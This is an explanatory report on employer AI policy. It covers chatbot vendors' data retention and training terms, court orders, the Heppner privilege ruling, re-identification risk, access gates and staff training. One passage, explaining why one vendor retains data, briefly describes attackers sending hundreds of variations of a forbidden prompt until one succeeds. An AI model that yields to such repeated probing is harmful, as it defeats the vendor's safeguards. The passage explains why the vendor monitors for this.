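These grids depend on the vendors' terms, which differ by company and by account. The table covers training and retention. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows follow those companies' own pages. The Google row relies partly on a weaker source, a blog comparison by Intelligibberish called *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026), although the blog's figure for chats that people have reviewed matches Google's own notice. "API" is the connection through which a company's own software sends prompts.

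| Account | Training on chats | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, business | No, unless the customer opts in | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise: until deletion, though Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more. API: up to 30 days in logs that OpenAI checks for abuse |
| Anthropic, consumer | Only if the user's setting allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Up to five years, in de-identified form, if the setting allows training |
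| Anthropic, business | No, unless the customer joins a partner programme | Claude Enterprise: indefinitely, though owners can set a limit of 30 days or more. API: 30 days |
| Google, consumer | Yes, by default | 18 months, which the user can change. Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |

Google and Microsoft have also long promised business customers not to train their general models on the customers' prompts without permission. Microsoft's consumer terms vary by plan, according to Intelligibberish, and its product names are easy to confuse. The Digital Transformation Agency warns Australian officials that Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise product while Microsoft Copilot is a public tool for individuals. A policy that approves "Copilot" is therefore unclear about which product staff may use.

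Opting out of training does not cover feedback. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps feedback and the attached data for five years. An employee who rates a summary of a contract may therefore let the provider keep the contract or train on it. The templates from Proskauer and Zywave do not mention rating buttons.

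Deleting a chat may also leave data behind. A file saved to a ChatGPT library can remain after the user deletes the chat, and OpenAI tells users to delete it separately. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but it cannot remove the chat from a model it has already trained. If its automated systems flag a consumer chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the flagging scores for up to seven.

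OpenAI allows only authorised staff and contractors to read consumer chats. They may do so to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI asks consumers not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used.

Enterprise accounts do not necessarily keep data for less time than personal accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic store enterprise chats indefinitely unless somebody changes the setting, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines. Under an enterprise contract, the employer decides how long to keep the data, and Anthropic acts on the employer's instructions. The employer may also read and export what staff have written, so an employee who wants to discuss a health problem with a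 chatbot has more privacy from her boss in a personal account.

Employers can also misread terms about data location, because storing data in a country is not the same as processing it there. OpenAI stores consumer content in the United States and elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, eligible business customers can choose among ten storage locations, including Europe, Japan, India and Australia. For the API, OpenAI offers processing within the region in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. An Australian customer's prompt may therefore be stored in Australia but processed on another continent.

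### No retention, with exceptions

The third column of the grid covers what vendors call "zero data retention", although some data may still be kept. Both companies offer it mainly for the API, and customers need approval to use it. At OpenAI, it excludes features that need stored data, such as saved conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs. If the model calls on an outside service, that service's own retention policy applies. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

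Anthropic limits zero-retention agreements to its API and to products that run on a company's API key, such as Anthropic's coding tool. They do not ordinarily cover Claude for Work, its chat product for offices. A company can therefore have a zero-retention agreement while most of its staff use a chat product that the agreement does not cover.

In 2026 the vendors also made the promise depend on the model. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and Anthropic cannot detect the pattern if it deletes each request immediately. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained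 text. A small group of approved reviewers can do so if, for example, software flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many businesses could not accept this. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The headline is too strong, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day minimum retention period by default. It offers eligible customers zero retention until a system is ready that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves.

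OpenAI used the dispute to distinguish itself. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated checks that look for patterns across requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive an alert giving the type of problem but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) pointed out that consumer plans don't include these protections. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models after written notice, and in cases of severe risk its staff may then read content that its software has flagged.

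An administrator who turns on retention so that developers can use the newest model moves the workspace one column to the left in the grid, perhaps without telling the people who wrote the policy. Employers who permit restricted data under a no-retention agreement need to name the product and the model, and reread the terms when either changes.

### What can override the terms

A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete data. The 2025 preservation order in The New York Times' lawsuit covered ChatGPT users and API customers, except customers with zero retention, because there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI no longer has to keep new chats, but it confirmed in its October update that it still held some user data from April to September 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed that OpenAI must still keep data from accounts the newspaper has flagged.

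The Times also wanted to read users' chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a hostile account from a party to the case, reports that the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, that the dispute narrowed to 20 million, and that OpenAI complied after losing an appeal to the district judge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. Those dates fall before the preservation order, so most of the chats presumably still existed because nobody had deleted them. In separate litigation, according to OpenAI, Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations.

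No employee whose chat was in the sample had done anything to attract the newspaper's attention. This is the practical argument for employers to keep work out of consumer accounts and to set a retention limit in enterprise ones. Anyone who sues the employer can also obtain old chats.

A breach can expose data held by a vendor without any court order. A contract would not have prevented the 2023 ChatGPT bug, though it may require the vendor to notify the customer quickly. Storing less data limits how much a breach can expose.

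Chats can also change hands when a vendor fails. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data is to transfer with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Few people use a companion app for work, but the case shows that stored conversations can be included in a vendor's sale. An enterprise customer can negotiate in advance for deletion or a right to leave if the vendor changes hands, while a consumer has only the protections that the terms and the court provide.

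### Legal advice and consumer chatbots

Information from a company's lawyers raises a separate problem. American attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but the client can lose this protection by sharing them. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a client's conversations with a chatbot were not protected (Rakoff, 2026).

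Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and his lawyers argued that privilege covered them.

Rakoff disagreed. Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner's exchanges with it were not communications between client and counsel. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's purpose was a closer question. He said he had meant to take the results to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff thought the answer might have been different if they had. Rakoff also refused to apply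 the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

A footnote matters more to employers than the main ruling. Heppner had typed information from his lawyers into Claude, and Rakoff held that even if it had been privileged, sharing it with Claude and Anthropic waived the privilege. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who pastes her company's legal advice into a consumer chatbot to get a plain-English version. The privilege normally belongs to the company, which could argue that she had no authority to waive it, but most companies would prefer to avoid that dispute.

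The *Heppner* ruling is narrower than some warnings suggest, because it comes from one trial court and other judges need not follow it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts it with a decision that year by a federal court in Michigan, in a civil case about a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that the ruling was flawed and threatens access to legal help, and ask whether a defendant who relied on an AI translator would lose privilege too.

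Rakoff's point about confidentiality may not apply to enterprise accounts, because the version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* he relied on does not cover accounts that an employer provides. But his point that Claude is not a lawyer applies to every account, and Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services that non-lawyers use to ask legal questions. The article advises businesses to have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. Legal advice therefore belongs in the restricted row of the grid, with the legal department deciding each case.

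### A sales proposal in the grid

Suppose a company that makes laboratory freezers is bidding to supply a hospital. Its proposal has two pages of product description copied from the company's website, a table of prices and discounts, and a page about the hospital that gives the names and phone numbers of its head of procurement and two colleagues. A saleswoman wants to use a chatbot to cut the proposal to one page.

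The product text is public. The prices are internal, though some companies would call them confidential because a competitor who knew the discount could beat it. The named contacts are confidential because they are personal data that the client supplied for a particular purpose. The whole document takes the highest of these tiers, confidential, so it cannot go into a consumer account. It may go into an enterprise account if the employer has approved that use and the company has not promised the hospital otherwise. She may use the in-house model if she is entitled to see the file.

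She could also split the document and use the chatbot only for the product description, which she may paste into any tool the employer allows. The description is the longest section and probably the one that most needs cutting, and she hardly needs a chatbot for the price table. Employees can often resolve an apparent conflict between caution and convenience by asking which part of a document the task requires.

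If she pasted everything into a personal account anyway, what happened to the data would depend on settings her employer cannot see. If training was switched on, Anthropic could keep the proposal in de-identified form for up to five years. If it was off, she could delete the chat and expect it to be gone within 30 days, unless Anthropic had to keep it for legal or safety reasons. At OpenAI, clicking the thumbs-up button could allow the company to use the entire exchange for training.

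### Removing the names

The obvious fix is to replace the three names with "Contact A", "Contact B" and "Contact C" and remove the phone numbers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a model that finds and removes details such as names and bank account numbers. OpenAI published the model, so a company can run it on its own machines and clean a text before sending it anywhere.

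Removing the names reduces the harm, because a stranger who saw the text could no longer phone the head of procurement. If nobody could work out who the client was, the proposal would drop to the data tier that covers its prices. The saleswoman could then use the enterprise account without special approval, but still not the consumer account, because of the prices.

But the page also describes the hospital's needs. Suppose it says that the client is a teaching hospital with 900 beds on the west coast that will move its blood bank into a new building in March. There might be 300 hospitals in the country, 20 of them teaching hospitals, four of those on the west coast, and one with a new blood bank. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they identify the client. They also identify a person, because the text still includes her job title, head of procurement, and a hospital usually has only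 one. A filter that looks for names and account numbers would probably not flag the blood bank.

OpenAI itself does not seem to consider such removal sufficient. Before it gave the Times' side access to the 20 million chats, it put them through a process intended to remove or mask private information. It also imposed tight access controls to stop the newspaper from copying and printing data not directly relevant to the case.

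The saleswoman can make the text safer by generalising. She can write "a large hospital" in a summary, remove the date, and use invented prices while she works on the layout. She should keep the list that matches "Contact A" to a real name out of the chat. Each change makes the answer a little less useful, and at some point it is quicker to use the approved tool.

### When harmless items add up

As with the blood bank, several low-tier items can combine to make a high-tier one. The freezer company's staff might ask a chatbot to tidy three internal documents: a job advertisement for technicians who speak Portuguese, a travel schedule with repeated trips to Lisbon, and an enquiry about warehouse rents. None would matter much alone, but anyone who read all three would guess that the company was about to open in Portugal, which the board may regard as restricted until it announces the move.

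Sensitive information can build up over several prompts. If a saleswoman asks about a different unnamed client each week, after a year her chat history will give a fair picture of her employer's discounts. Vendors also combine information across conversations to detect misuse that may not be apparent in any single one. Axios reported that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

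Assistants that search a company's files make it easier to combine information, because an employee can ask for everything on a subject and get a digest of forty documents that nobody had previously read together. The digest is a new document, and if it inherits the tier of its sources, it will be marked internal whatever it reveals. Data owners can handle the predictable cases by giving compilations a higher tier than their parts, as many companies already do with customer lists. In other cases, employees have to consider what a competitor could work out from the whole conversation, and software that checks one file or one prompt at a time will be of little help.

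## What staff must do before they get access

Staff cannot be expected to follow rules about data tiers that they have never heard of. Many employers therefore use an access gate, a condition that a person must meet before the employer switches on their account for an approved tool. The gate may be one click on "I agree", or it may involve a request, a course, a test and a manager's signature.

### The steps and the records they leave

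A full gate has eight steps. Few employers are likely to use them all, and the order varies.

| Step | Record | Who may rely on it later |
|---|---|---|
| Request, or automatic eligibility | Who asked, for which tool and what purpose, or the rule that made them eligible | Managers checking whether actual use matches the stated purpose |
| Course | Date and version of the course | The employer, before a regulator, client or court |
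| Test | Score and number of attempts | Trainers, to find rules that people misunderstand |
| Attestation | Signature, date and version of the policy | The employer in a disciplinary case, or the employee if the rule came later |
| Manager's approval | Name, date and any limits | Auditors asking who accepted the risk |
| Account set-up | Role, tools and permitted data tiers | Security staff investigating a leak |
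| Renewal | New dates and signatures | Auditors looking for lapsed access |
| Withdrawal | Date and reason | The employer, or a former user whom someone blames for later activity |

Employers use access requests to learn what staff want the tool for and to ration licences. Many vendors charge per user, so managers ask what the company would gain from each licence. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, described this obstacle in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. His bank pays only for the computing staff use on its own portal, so idle accounts cost nothing and the bank has less reason to ration access.

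Other organisations give staff access without requiring a request. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with an email inviting employees to try it. Automatic eligibility is quick, but it leaves no record of what each employee intended to use the tool for. If a payroll clerk later uses it to rank job applicants, her employer can hold her only to the general policy.

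Course records are weak evidence of what staff have learned, because they may show only that someone finished the course. The template by O'Keefe and colleagues lets an employer require a skills assessment as well as attendance before anyone uses AI for work. Employers can also use the combined test results to check the policy itself. If half the staff think a personal account is acceptable for client files, the policy probably needs rewriting.

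An attestation is a recorded statement by an employee that they have read a policy and will follow it. In the acknowledgment that O'Keefe and colleagues drafted, the signer also declares that she understands the policy. Her signature serves as proof that she knew the rules, and is meant to help the employer if she argues that the policy is an employment contract. It proves little about what she remembers. *AI Policies Aren't Retained During Onboarding, Survey Says* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which more than one in ten employees who received an AI policy when they joined had retained little or none of it. The true share may be higher if the employees were judging their own memory, since people often don't notice that they have forgotten a rule.

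An employee's signature covers only the version of the policy she signed. An employer that revises its policy every six months needs a fresh attestation each time, or at least a record that it told staff about the change. Otherwise, an employee facing discipline under a rule added in March can point out that she signed in January.

A court may end up relying on these records, as a case in April 2026 showed. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, had filed a document containing false AI-generated citations in a bankruptcy case. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reported that Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised to the judge by letter. He assured the court that no lawyer at the firm gets generative AI tools before completing two training modules, and that the firm tracks and verifies completion. Law360's *Sullivan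 & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reported that the modules tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and treat a failure to check AI output as a breach of firm policy.

The training record helped the firm show that it had taken the risk seriously, but it also made the lapse harder to excuse, because the firm could hardly say that nobody had been warned. Carrier Management (2026) reported that people had not followed the firm's AI policies, that a second review had also missed the errors, and that the letter did not name the AI program. Either a trained lawyer ignored the training or somebody used a tool that the access requirement did not cover, and such a requirement cannot prevent either.

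Access is simplest to withdraw when an employee leaves, because IT can close her main login and every tool behind it at once. When she changes jobs within the organisation, outdated access is easier to miss because she still needs most of her accounts. Someone who moves from human resources to marketing may keep an assistant that can search personnel files until her access is reviewed at renewal. Breaches need a separate rule. O'Keefe and colleagues let the company "suspend use of the AI Tool" during an investigation, which could mean switching off the chatbot for everyone. An employer copying that clause would do better to add the power to suspend one person's account.

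### Training before access

Colgate-Palmolive requires all employees to take training before they can use its AI Hub, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI Focus Shifts to Innovation at Colgate-Palmolive*. The hub hosts internal versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, along with image generators. The training covers the company's guardrails and responsible AI principles, and gives practical advice on choosing tasks and writing prompts. Staff are allowed to enter proprietary knowledge into the hub, which is a good reason to train them first, since people who get used to typing company secrets into one chatbot may do the same in another.

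Staff at Procter & Gamble, a larger rival, must "undergo and pass governance training" before they use ChatPG, its internal tool, according to Consumer Goods Technology's *P&G’s ChatPG Generative AI Tool Scaling Across Business*. The company tested ChatPG with thousands of people and launched it across the business within two to three months. The team received 8,000 requests in the first two hours. ChatPG had reached 30,000 users by the time of the report, while the company had about 107,000 employees in mid-2023. The training requirement may partly explain why ChatPG had not reached more of them, but many presumably work in factories and have little use for a chatbot.

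BNY, a large American bank, shows that a compulsory course need not delay access for long. OpenAI, which supplies the bank and has an interest in a flattering account, reports that all employees must complete training before they can use Eliza, the bank's AI platform. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* reports that the bank has trained and onboarded 99 per cent of its employees, up from just over a third in January of the same year. The bank also ran hackathons and bootcamps and had senior leaders talk about AI, which presumably gave people a reason to finish the course.

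Samsung belongs in this group too, since it planned to open outside chatbots in 2026 only to staff who had completed security training.

### Training after access

Citi gave staff access to its AI tools before requiring them to take a course on writing prompts. In autumn 2025 the bank made the course compulsory for everyone who already had access, about 180,000 people, HR Dive reported. Paoli (2025), in *Citi begins retraining 175,000 employees in working with AI*, described the course as adaptive, adjusting to what the learner already knows. Experts can finish in under ten minutes, while beginners need about thirty. Citi does not require anyone to use AI in daily work.

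By the time Citi announced the course, staff had entered more than 6.5 million prompts that year, or about 36 for each person with access, roughly one a week. If Citi had required training before access, some of that use would have come later. Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (2026), published at the end of April, reported that "most" of the 180,000 people with access had completed the training. More than 80 per cent were using the tools regularly, so some regular users may still have been untrained about seven months after the course became compulsory.

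The two courses are only partly comparable, because Procter & Gamble's is about governance while Citi's teaches people to get better answers. Employees can learn to write better prompts later, since clumsy ones only waste their own time, but an employee who doesn't know which data to keep out can do harm with her first prompt. It therefore makes sense to teach the data rules before access, which might take ten minutes, and leave the rest for the following month. Unless the employer suspends the accounts of people who miss that later deadline, they can ignore the compulsory course.

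Reports differ on whether JPMorgan's AI training covers all new hires or only those in one division. In May 2024 Mary Erdoes, who runs the bank's asset and wealth management division, told investors about AI training for new hires. CIO Dive reported that the bank was adding prompt training to onboarding within her division, while PYMNTS's *JPMorgan: All New Employees Will Receive AI Training* applied her statement to the whole bank, as Paoli did in 2025. The narrower reading seems safer for 2024 because Erdoes was speaking about her own division, though the bank may have extended the training since.

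Training new hires is different from making training a condition of access. JPMorganChase says it opened LLM Suite to "eligible employees", and Waldron described it to American Banker as a self-service tool for the whole firm. AI News summed up the approach as opening access widely and mandating nothing. The bank's long-serving staff never went through the new onboarding, so it could not have been a condition of access for them.

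Compulsory training of any kind may be uncommon. In one small survey, only 12 of 103 workers whose employers had an AI policy reported it.

### Homeland Security's changing conditions

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set some of the earliest detailed conditions for staff access to generative AI. In October 2023 Eric Hysen, its chief information officer and first chief AI officer, issued a memo on commercial tools. According to MeriTalk, the memo let staff use tools on a conditionally approved list, then including ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2, but only with publicly available information. Staff first had to get a supervisor's approval and complete training on responsible use of AI, alongside the department's yearly courses on personal information and cybersecurity. The department's privacy assessment, published the next month, made the generative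 AI course annual and required users to follow special rules of behaviour.

The assessment also rated the risk that staff would mishandle personal information in a tool's output as only "partially mitigated" by training and rules.

DHS later closed this route for at least part of its workforce. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told members of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, that a new department policy barred them from using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work. They could instead use three government tools, including DHSChat, which they opened with their identity cards. Training for DHSChat was optional.

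Compulsory steps were back in force by December. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) announced that all its personnel could use GenAI.mil and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. DHS required every user, including contractors, to read the rules of behaviour in full and complete two general courses, one on privacy and one on cybersecurity. The order did not list the 2023 generative AI course as a prerequisite. What staff learned about false answers before their first prompt would therefore have depended mainly on how carefully they read the rules.

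The Department of Homeland Security's current AI directive took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) found it mostly in line with the 2025 version. The one large change is that the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in it, including the prohibitions on certain uses. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that they undermine the rules and objected that they need no independent review, public notice or end date.

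Most employers need some way to make exceptions, so the waiver itself is less troubling than the lack of a public record. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lets a chief AI officer waive certain government-wide requirements, but the department must report each waiver to the White House budget office, post a redacted summary and review the waiver regularly.

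Other public bodies ask for less before access. The Department of Energy approved its policy on 29 December 2025 and gave itself six months to set mandatory training requirements. At the US Department of the Interior, training is only "highly encouraged". According to the Massachusetts Municipal Association, Massachusetts began giving ChatGPT to state employees in 2026, one group of agencies at a time, with optional training.

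### Gates for different jobs

Employers usually control access by role. The human resources system records each person's job, and the identity system, which handles logins, uses that record to assign them to a group. The group determines which tools and, in some systems, which folders they can use. When their job title changes, their group should change too. The template by O'Keefe and colleagues also has a list of approved jobs, and an employee whose job is not on it should expect to explain the purpose and the business case.

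Most staff need only a chatbot limited to internal material, for which they take the general course and sign an attestation. Developers can do more damage because their tools run code and connect to other systems, but developers are also better placed to notice when something goes wrong. Citi first opened Arc, its platform for building AI agents, to developers for specific, well-defined uses, and plans to widen access over time. Employers often ask developers to take extra training on writing secure code and keeping passwords out of prompts.

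People who handle client data need approval from someone who knows what the company has promised its clients, and that is often not their own manager. Some must also follow a professional body's rules. The Coast Guard reminds staff with professional licences that their use of AI must comply with the licensing authority's rules as well as the Coast Guard's. Managers need training both to use the tool and to approve other people's use, because a manager who has never used it cannot judge whether a request makes sense.

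American courts and agencies treat company training as one sign that a contractor is really an employee, with the rights that follow. O'Keefe and colleagues think a course that everybody takes may not count for much, but a company might still keep the contractors' version short and confined to its own rules. A contractor's account should expire with the contract, because human resources may not be tracking the departure of someone who was never on the payroll.

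Role-based access also has to cover what the assistant can reach. Kervin (2026), in *Canadian workers are using AI faster than employers are training them*, warned that an approved assistant might get more access than a task needs. An assistant that searches an employee's shared folders will also search any she should have lost access to years ago, so the employer needs to remove her outdated permissions before opening her account.

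### What the gate cannot stop

Access requirements control only the approved tool. Employees can open a consumer account in seconds while they wait, so slow access can increase the risk that the requirements are meant to reduce.

Massachusetts's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* bars staff from opening their own ChatGPT accounts with a state email address and requires them to use the licence the state assigns them. Staff who don't want to wait for a licence can still sign up with a private address, and under a phased rollout some agencies wait months longer than others. Department of the Interior staff may use personal accounts for non-sensitive material, which gives them a permitted tool while they wait but less reason to switch to the approved one.

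### A new analyst's first week

Suppose the company that makes laboratory freezers hires a sales analyst. Its gate has all the steps, and every detail here is invented.

Human resources enters an employee's job title, which makes her eligible for the company's enterprise chatbot but does not give her access. She submits a request, giving her purpose as "summarising meeting notes and tidying reports". She also ticks a box to say she will handle client data, which sends the request to her manager and means she must take a second course.

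On Tuesday she completes the general course in 25 minutes and scores seven out of ten on the test, one short of a pass. One of her wrong answers is about whether a proposal is safe to put into a personal chatbot once the client's name has been removed. She rereads the page that covers this, passes on her second attempt and signs the attestation for version 3 of the policy.

Her manager is travelling on Wednesday, so her access request sits in his inbox. She has a summary of customer complaints due that afternoon and a free chatbot on her phone. The access requirements don't prevent her from photographing the complaints log, which names hospitals and staff. The course is fresh in her mind, and she writes the summary herself, which takes two hours.

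On Thursday morning the manager approves her to use internal material, but not client data until she finishes the second course. The identity system adds her to the right group, and her account opens within the hour. In her first prompt she pastes the company's procedure for logging freezer faults, an internal document, and asks for a one-page checklist. She compares the answer with the original and finds that it omits the step for recording the serial number.

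She spent less than an hour meeting the requirements but waited three days for access. Almost all the delay came from one unanswered message, so more training staff or a shorter course would hardly have helped. The company could let a deputy approve requests. It could also let new employees use the chatbot for internal material as soon as they pass the test, and require the manager's approval only for client data, where his judgement is useful.

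## What the training teaches and whether it works

The new analyst at the freezer company finished her general course in 25 minutes. A course that short can cover only the most useful facts, so the employer has to choose them carefully. The employer also needs a way to find out whether the course changes how staff behave, but many employers record only who finished.

### What a typical course covers

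General courses on generative AI usually cover how the models work and fail, which data may go into which tool, how to write prompts, how to check the answers, which uses the employer forbids, and how to report a mistake.

Staff need to know a little about how a language model works to understand why its answers need checking. The model builds its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Likely text is often true, but a false sentence can be just as likely, so an invented book title reads like a real one. Asimov AI, an Italian company that sells AI software for legislative work, explains these errors to each new customer, including how far they can be prevented. It describes this training in the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), which collects 28 organisations' accounts of their own training. AI literacy is the EU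 AI Act's term for the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks.

Training on data explains the employer's data tiers with examples. A rule about confidential material is little use to a saleswoman until she learns that a client's phone number is confidential. Collibra, which sells data-management software, teaches all its staff to consider the type of data, the effect on people and the amount of human oversight, and to send risky uses to the legal team. But the company reports that employees often don't notice AI features in software they already use, so they can't apply the rules there.

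Prompting lessons teach people to give the model enough context, describe the answer they want, and revise the request when the first answer is poor. Checking answers is harder to teach because what counts as an error depends on the job. Anekanta AI, a small British company, trains its staff to tell good outputs from bad ones and to challenge the bad ones. It also lets them admit errors without punishment, which gives them more reason to report mistakes than staff have under the many policies that threaten dismissal.

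### The German regulator's three stages

Germany's federal network regulator, which advises companies on the AI Act, suggests building up knowledge gradually. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page sets out three stages:

- Basic training covers the terms and history of data and AI, the main technologies, and general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play.
- Advanced training covers the organisation's own role as a developer or user of AI, how its systems work, their particular risks, and their legal classification.
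- Role-specific training concentrates on the technical, legal or ethical questions that arise in a particular job.

An employee who has completed only the basic stage might know something about the history of AI but not whether she may paste a contract into a chatbot. The regulator says its outline is neither binding nor exhaustive, so an employer can teach the data rules first.

Smals, a Belgian IT organisation that works for public administrations, varies its training by role. Everyone learns what AI can and cannot do, which internal policies apply, and how to use a chatbot for basic tasks. Staff who promote AI within the organisation learn to pick suitable uses, while data protection officers and lawyers study ethics, governance and compliance. Before a new AI project starts, Smals also teaches the people involved about that system's risks, and teaches the subject experts how to evaluate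 it and which errors to expect.

The Bundesnetzagentur wants employers to begin by finding out who uses which systems, for what purpose and at what risk. EU law obliges employers to support AI literacy but prescribes no course, so they must choose the content, depth and delivery, as the think tank interface pointed out in a 2026 policy brief.

### Safe use and more use

Employers teach data rules, forbidden uses and reporting to make AI use safer, and they teach prompting and how to choose tasks to get more out of the tools. An employer can achieve one of these goals without the other.

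*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines "AI interaction competence" as the skills and habits that let someone use generative AI effectively and reliably at work, including writing precise prompts, verifying the output, and improving it over several rounds. The definition does not mention confidentiality, so a saleswoman could meet it while pasting a hospital's contact list into her personal account.

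In the EU AI Office's collection, the courses that everyone must take mostly teach safe use. The general training at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, covers company policies, ethics and responsibility. Collibra's covers confidentiality, security, privacy, intellectual property and bias. Departmental and optional courses tend to teach more effective use. At TIM, an Italian telecoms company, sales staff learn prompting for analysing offers and customers. Citi's prompting course is an exception, because it is compulsory for everyone with access.

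Overall, the programmes lean towards encouraging use, judging by what employers count as success. OpenSky, an Irish IT company, reports a 65 per cent rise in employees' use of specific AI tools. Eyer, a Norwegian start-up, monitors how many people use AI tools after training. Smals plans to count proposals for automating work, and the Italian insurer Generali attributes over 18 new services to skills from its programme. These are reasonable goals for a company that has paid for the tools. But people who use a chatbot more often have more chances to paste in the wrong file, and none of the 28 organisations reports how often staff made that mistake before and after training.

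INECO, a Spanish transport engineering company, taught employees about data leakage, limited their use of public chatbots such as ChatGPT, and moved to secure ones. Because it did all this together, nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the teaching.

### Formats, lengths and refreshers

The 28 entries in the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* come from a survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the AI Act. More than half are technology or telecoms companies, whose staff presumably start with more knowledge than most. The companies describe their own programmes, which the Commission says it does not endorse or evaluate. In November 2025 the Commission relaunched the collection with more than 40 examples, some from the public sector (European Commission, *Revamped repository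 of AI literacy practices*, 2025).

The table shows how six of the original organisations train their staff.

| Employer | What staff take | Repeats and updates | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERBUND, Austrian electricity company | Voluntary 50-minute session, ending with questions and a quiz | New topic every month | 25% of all staff reached in eight months |
| Mural, American maker of online whiteboards | Compulsory course for everyone, plus a live session for the AI team | Two weekly office hours for the AI team's legal questions | 93% completed the general course |
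| Gjensidige, Norwegian insurer | Compulsory online course, then training by role | Repeats "at appropriate intervals" | Too early to measure |
| Workday, American software company | Part of the code-of-conduct training, with more for AI developers | Every year | AI projects meet internal standards |
| Credo AI, American software company | Compulsory training for new staff, plus video tutorials | In-person training twice a year, content updated yearly | Still developing measures |
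| Generali, Italian insurer | Basic courses for all, with an assessment before harder ones | Content reviewed every year | About 40% of participants saw their role evolve |

Course lengths vary widely. TIM reports 25,000 hours of training on machine learning and data science for 7,000 employees, or about three and a half hours each. Its courses for personnel, sales and finance staff come to 12.5 hours per person. It also plans 30,000 hours for almost its entire workforce, which would give each person a little under two hours. At the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, an introduction to generative and responsible AI reached more than 1,200 employees in two sessions. With about 600 people in each, few can have practised much or asked a question.

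VERBUND keeps its sessions voluntary because it believes that making them compulsory would reduce enthusiasm. It acknowledges that some groups have stayed away. Absence is acceptable for a talk on AI and the creative industries, one of its topics, but not for training on the rule about customer data, because the employees who stay away may be the ones who need it.

Employers also disagree about how often to refresh the material. Enzai, a small company that sells AI governance software, revises its programme every month. Credo AI argues that employees soon fall behind after a single course. The Bundesnetzagentur sets no schedule and recommends refreshers when needed, for example when the AI systems or their uses change. Waiting for a change makes sense for facts about products, which are often out of date, but less so for the data rules, which people forget even though they stay the same.

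### What employers know about the effects

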